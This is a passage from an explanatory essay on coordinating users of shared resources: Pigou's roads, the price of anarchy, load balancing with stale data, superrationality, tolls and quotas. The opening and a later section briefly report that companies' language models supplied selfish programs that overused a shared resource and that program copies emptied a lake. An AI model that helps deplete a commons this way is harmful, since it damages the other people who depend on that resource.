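| 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% | 19% | 15% |

The large groups used a much more even mix of vendors than the small ones but did far worse. These figures are averages over 100 simulations, so any single population may have been less mixed than the table shows. Using more vendors did not make up for a lack of restraint, since four fifths of the users in the large groups had asked for a selfish program and all three companies' models had supplied one.

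## Can one shared system protect a resource better than many different ones?

The operator of a shared system can coordinate its own users without having to guess what they will do, for example by sending 500 cars down one road and the next 500 down another. Users who choose independently have to guess what the others will do, however varied their methods are.

A game called the Kolkata restaurant problem illustrates how much such an operator can add. Suppose 100 people each choose one of 100 restaurants, each with a single meal. If two or more people choose the same restaurant, none of them eats. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, random choice feeds about 37% of people in a large group, and learning from experience raises that to between 50% and 80%. A system that sends each person to a different restaurant feeds everyone.

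Nobody has a reason to ignore that system, because all the restaurants are equally good. Coordination is much harder when one option is better for each user but worse for the group.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described such a case in 1920, using two roads. In the modern version, the first road always takes an hour. The second takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes an hour if everyone uses it and half an hour if half do.

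The second road is never slower than the first, so self-interested drivers all take it and every trip lasts an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would arrive after 30 minutes and half after 60, for an average of 45. No other split does better, because the average trip in hours is

*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1,

which is lowest when *x* is one half.

Diverse forecasts would not help these drivers, because the second road is at least as fast whatever traffic a driver expects. At El Farol, by contrast, someone who expects a crowd stays at home.

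When everyone takes the second road, the drivers are in a Nash equilibrium, since none of them can gain by switching alone. The traffic researcher John Wardrop set out two principles in 1952 that separate this outcome from the best one:

- Under the first principle, all the routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker.
- Under the second, the average journey time is as short as possible.

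Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) explain in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the first principle describes exactly the Nash equilibria when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. The price of anarchy is the average travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the shortest possible average. In Pigou's example it is 60/45, or 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic. This bound assumes a very large number of drivers. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that the bound rises to 5/2 for a limited number of drivers who each add a noticeable load.

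The loss can be much larger when a road slows down suddenly as it fills. Suppose the second road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it has almost no delay until nearly everyone is on it. Selfish drivers still spend an hour on every trip. But if 21% of them took the first road, the others would need only about five minutes, and the average would fall to 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is then 3.5, and it grows without limit as the delays get steeper.

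The possible gain from coordination also depends on demand. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that the ratio in Pigou's example is 1 with half as many drivers, because everyone can use the second road without loss to the group. As traffic grows, the ratio rises to a peak of 4/3 and then falls back towards 1. With four times as many drivers it is 1.07, because most of them take the first road with or without coordination.

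Real networks may have less to gain than the worst case suggests. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for the ratio of average trip time under selfish routing to that under perfect routing in Singapore, which implies that perfect routing would shorten the average trip by at most 10% to 18%. Some trips can lose more than the average, though. According to *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021), selfish routing can make the longest trip in a network any number of times longer than necessary, even when delays increase only linearly with traffic.

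### One app or several?

An app can spread its users over Pigou's two roads even if its operator wants only to minimise those users' average travel time. If the app serves all the drivers, it will split them evenly, because every delay on the second road falls on its users. If several apps share the drivers, each operator ignores the delays that its users cause for the other apps' users. The table shows the result when the apps are the same size, their users follow the advice, and each operator does the best it can for its own users given what the others do.

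| Number of apps | Share of drivers on the second road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 45 minutes |
| Two | 67% | 46.7 minutes |
| Four | 80% | 50.4 minutes |
| Nine | 90% | 54.6 minutes |
| None, each driver chooses alone | 100% | 60 minutes |

In this example, crowding therefore increases with the number of providers, even though each one works perfectly. A second provider does little harm, but with nine, almost two thirds of the gain from coordination is lost.

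An app's advantage can easily be lost if drivers can leave it. Suppose one app serves half the drivers and the rest choose for themselves, all taking the second road. The app does best by sending half its users down each road, which puts 75% of all drivers on the second. A trip takes 45 minutes on that road and 60 on the first, so the app's users average 52.5 minutes and everyone else takes 45. All the drivers are better off than they would be without the app, but those who don't use it gain twice as much. They would lose most of that gain if too many users also left the app.

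### Advice that users want to follow

A shared system can sometimes give people different instructions that they all want to follow. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 1, and one who waits gains nothing. If both go, they crash and each loses 10.

Without a signal, drivers who reason identically can only randomise between going and waiting. In equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11. Both wait 83% of the time, they crash 0.8% of the time, and on average neither gains anything.

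A traffic light could show green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. The driver who sees red stops, because the other has green and going would cause a crash, and the driver who sees green goes, because the other will stop and waiting would waste the turn. Each driver gains 0.5 on average, and they never crash.

Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Each user receives a private recommendation and does best by following it, as long as the others follow theirs. Here the correlation steadies demand because it makes drivers choose differently. A signal that gives each recipient a different instruction, as a traffic light does, would also help two copies of one model that must choose different charging points.

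But no such signal can produce an even split on Pigou's roads. A driver who is told to take the first road would save 30 minutes by ignoring the advice. That leaves a few situations in which users might accept a worse option:

- **The sacrifice is small.** Google's rerouting experiment used alternatives that took about as long as the usual route, so drivers had little reason to object.
- **Users take turns, and the operator can exclude cheats.** If the app assigns roads by lot every morning, drivers average 45 minutes. Ignoring a bad draw saves 30 minutes once. A driver who then loses access to the second road spends an extra 15 minutes per trip on average, so cheating doesn't pay for someone who expects to make more than two further trips.
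- **Someone compensates them,** for example with money from those who got the faster road.
- **One owner bears all the delays,** as with a taxi company's own fleet.

An app can't bar anyone from a public road, so it can't enforce turn-taking there by itself. The operator of a charging station or loading bay can enforce turn-taking because it controls who gets in. Hiding the quicker option might work for a while, but a rival app could reveal it.

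Not every driver has to follow the advice, either. If half the drivers in Pigou's example follow advice that splits them evenly between the two roads and the rest take the second road, the average trip takes 48.75 minutes, which achieves three quarters of the possible time saving.

### Why the least busy server becomes the busiest

Computing jobs go where they are sent, so data centres show how well a common rule can work when compliance isn't a problem. The obvious rule is to send each job to the server with the shortest queue. This works well if the queue lengths are current, but collecting them takes time.

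Suppose each new job goes to the server with the shortest listed queue, and the list is updated after every 50 jobs. If one of 100 servers is idle and the others have five jobs each, all 50 jobs go to the idle server, which then has by far the longest queue. After the next update, another 50 jobs all go to a different server. Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, compares this to a supermarket announcing a new checkout, which quickly gets the longest queue. In simulations with 100 servers at 90% load, this rule did worse than choosing a server at random even when the information was only slightly old.

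A small change avoids most of the rush if each job picks two servers at random and joins the one that seems less busy. *Balanced allocation* (Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal, 2026) simulated this rule with 1,000 servers at 95% load. The table shows the average number of jobs at each server, including the one in progress. In the last column, about five new jobs per server had arrived since the information was collected.

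| Servers compared | Current information | Old information |
|---|---|---|
| One (random choice) | 18.75 | 18.87 |
| Two | 3.24 | 5.88 |
| Three | 2.40 | 6.57 |
| Four | 2.11 | 7.42 |

Comparing more servers is always better when the information is current, but when it is old, comparing four is worse than comparing two, because more jobs go to the same apparently empty servers.

A second option helps so much because a job joins a long queue only if both of its options have one. If a tenth of the servers are crowded, only about 1% of jobs draw two crowded ones. Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman, in *The Power of Two Random Choices*, describe how this effect compounds, because when few queues are long, even fewer become very long. At load *λ*, the share of servers with at least *i* jobs is *λ*^*i* under random choice, but *λ*^(2^*i* − 1) when each job compares two servers. At 95% load, 70%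 of servers have seven or more jobs under random choice, and about 0.15% do under the two-server rule.

The two-server rule also copes with sudden demand. In one simulation, Diwan and colleagues briefly raised the load above total capacity four times. Under random choice, the average queue measured after the recovery periods was 32 jobs, up from 19 without the bursts. Under the two-server rule, it was 3.2 jobs with or without them.

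All the jobs in these simulations follow the same rule, and their random draws are enough to spread them out. Mitzenmacher found that varying the age of the information also works. When each job used queue lengths from a different, random time in the past, even the rule of joining the shortest queue did much better.

How old load information can be and still help depends on the rule for choosing a server. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) gives figures for one of Mitzenmacher's examples, with time measured in average job lengths. Choosing the least loaded of all 100 servers beats choosing the less loaded of two by more than 70% if updates come at intervals shorter than 0.1. Choosing between two beats random choice up to an interval of 36, but at an interval of 100, random choice is twice as good.

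A system with more knowledge can do better than any of these fixed rules. Dahlin's method uses the age of the information and the rate of new jobs to set each server's share of jobs. It outperformed existing methods by as much as 60% when the information was moderately old, but it can do badly if the estimated rate is wrong. Mitzenmacher tested a simpler method that adds each job to the shared list as soon as it chooses a server. This beat the two-server rule when updates were rare, for much the same reason that showing remaining capacity helped the freight shippers.

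Mitzenmacher also tested what happens if some jobs break the two-server rule and join the shortest queue on the whole list. The table again gives times in average job lengths.

| Age of information | Share that break the rule | Average time for the others | Average time for rule-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.22 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.26 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.81 | 6.89 |
| 10 | 25% | 8.24 | 10.94 |

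Users benefit from breaking the rule when the information is fresh. When it is old, a large group of rule-breakers slows everyone down, especially themselves, and their jobs take longer than the 10 job lengths needed under random choice. An operator with old information may therefore find it easier to persuade users to follow the rule, provided the users understand this.

### Can identical reasoners choose restraint?

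Rules and operators might be unnecessary if users who think alike could work out that they should all hold back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985), he asked 20 friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and each choice counted against all 19 other players. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing.

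If everyone cooperated, each would earn $57, and if everyone defected, each would earn $19. Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same conclusion, just as two pupils who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Either everyone then cooperates or everyone defects, and cooperation pays more. Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

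Hofstadter agrees that one player's choice has no effect on the others, but argues that a player's own conclusion is evidence of what similar players will conclude. The usual objection is that, without such an effect, defecting always earns more. Fourteen of the 20 friends did defect and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each.

Even if you accept the argument, it supports cooperating only when the players are very similar. Suppose another player makes the same choice as you with probability *m*, whichever you choose. Cooperating then earns 3*m* on average, and defecting earns *m* + 5(1 − *m*). Cooperating is better only if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random made the same choice 56% of the time, mostly because so many of them defected.

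The argument is most convincing for exact copies of a program that face the same situation. But copies don't always show restraint. The copies that fished in a lake emptied it in the first month.

The argument can also fail because of what Hofstadter calls "reverberant doubt". Suppose 20 people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that all 19 others will hold back too. If they decide independently, each must have less than about an 11% chance of pressing. With 1,000 players, that limit falls to about 0.2%. A player who notices a slight doubt should expect the others to have it too, which is a reason for more doubt. Hofstadter thinks that quick reasoners could reason their way to pressing sooner than slow ones.

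When only one user can succeed, superrational players have to randomise. Hofstadter imagines a billion-dollar prize offered to 20 people and awarded only if exactly one of them claims it. If they all reason the same way without randomising, they all claim or all abstain, and nobody wins. Their best common plan is for each to claim with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time. They must also keep to the plan when the random draw goes against them, even though it is tempting to claim anyway. A coordinator that picked one person at random would produce a winner every time.

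The argument is simpler for an operator. A company that writes the rule for all the agents in a fishery chooses whether they all hold back or none do, because its decision causes them all to act alike. If it controls only a tenth of the boats, most of the benefit of its restraint goes to its competitors, as with the nine apps.

### Limiting total use

None of this adds capacity or regrowth, so if total demand is too high, something has to limit it.

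A toll does this by charging users for the harm they cause to others. When 500 of 1,000 drivers are on Pigou's second road, one more car delays each of them by 3.6 seconds, or 30 minutes in total. The right toll is therefore worth 30 minutes of a driver's time. Counting the toll, both roads then take the equivalent of an hour, so drivers have no reason to leave the even split. Roughgarden and Tardos describe the general principle that selfish drivers choose the best routes for the group if they must count the delay they add for everyone else as part of their own travel time on each road.

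The toll shortens the average trip to 45 minutes but leaves the drivers no better off. Half still spend an hour on the first road, and the other half spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. If the collector shares the money equally among all the drivers, each receives the equivalent of 15 minutes.

Delays can sometimes replace payments. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that slowing the second road under some conditions can eliminate the whole loss in Pigou's example. For instance, a traffic light at the entrance could make the trip take a full hour whenever more than half the drivers try to use the road. Once the road is half full, nobody gains by joining it, and those already on it still need only 30 minutes. This approach doesn't eliminate the loss everywhere, since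 across all pairs of roads with linear delays, the best such design can only guarantee a ratio of about 1.19.

A quota directly limits how much is taken, which matters when demand is unpredictable. Suppose a tax on fish normally keeps the catch at 90 tonnes a year. If the price of fish doubles, fishers may find it worth paying the tax on 130 tonnes, whereas a quota would still hold the catch to 90. Setting a fish tax too low is more serious than setting a road toll too low, because overfishing can destroy the stock, while a low toll delays drivers by a few minutes until someone corrects it.

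A fixed quota can also destroy a stock if conditions change. The fishing ground in the earlier example regrows by 100 tonnes a year when it holds 500 tonnes. If disease cuts the stock to 300 tonnes, it regrows by only 84 tonnes, so a quota of 100 tonnes shrinks it further every year. A rule that allows boats to take a fifth of the current stock would limit the catch to 60 tonnes and let the stock recover, but someone would have to measure the stock.

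Local users often know the resource best. Ostrom describes many communities that managed a commons by making their own rules, monitoring each other and punishing offenders. A farmer on a Nepalese irrigation canal can see when a neighbour takes water out of turn, which a distant ministry can't. Communities are more likely to develop such rules when their members depend on the resource, can see its condition and trust each other. The rules also vary from place to place, and this diversity can be valuable because each rule fits its own resource. Giving farmers on the same canal different rules would not have this benefit.

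Local rules work less well when users can't exclude outsiders or don't know each other, so a toll or booking system seems more realistic for app users. Whatever form the limit takes, it can be the same for everyone, as it was for the language models that avoided depleting their lake.

### What a single coordinator puts at risk

A coordinator that serves everyone also passes on its mistakes to everyone, as with the false closure of the A9. Suppose five fishing grounds each need a limit on catches, and any estimate of a safe limit has a 10% chance of being so high that the fish stock collapses. If one agency uses a single estimate for all five grounds, there is a 10% chance of losing them all. If five agencies make independent mistakes, the chance of losing all five falls to 0.001%, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 41%. The average loss is half a ground in both cases.

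Separate agencies are better if a surviving ground can feed people or restock the others. But a single agency that pools everyone's data might make fewer mistakes, so the benefit of independence has to outweigh the loss of accuracy.

A coordinator can also stop working, and the harm depends on what users do next. If schedulers using the two-server rule lost all their information and chose at random, the average queue would grow from about 3 jobs to 19. The system would be slow but wouldn't collapse. Users would do worse if they all fell back on the same outdated list. A common rule also doesn't require a central computer that everyone depends on, because many separate schedulers can each run the two-server rule.

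A coordinator may protect the resource without benefiting its users. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, the bar sets prices to maximise its long-run profit while keeping attendance within capacity. It therefore has a reason to prevent crowding, but also to charge as much as customers will pay.

Pigou's roads show how far these goals can diverge. Suppose a company owns the second road and charges a toll worth *t* hours. Drivers use the road until its travel time plus the toll equals one hour, so the share of drivers on it is 1 − *t* and the company's revenue is *t*(1 − *t*). Revenue is highest when the toll is worth 30 minutes, which is also the toll that minimises average travel time. A company that cares only about profit would therefore choose that toll and keep the entire gain.

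This agreement between profit and efficiency doesn't hold for every network. *Should Congestion Tolls Be Set by the Government or by the Private Sector?*, a discussion paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that private tolls would lengthen commutes and raise less money than government tolls. But a public operator that minimises only drivers' travel time may send traffic through a town like Leonia, because its calculation leaves out the people who live there.
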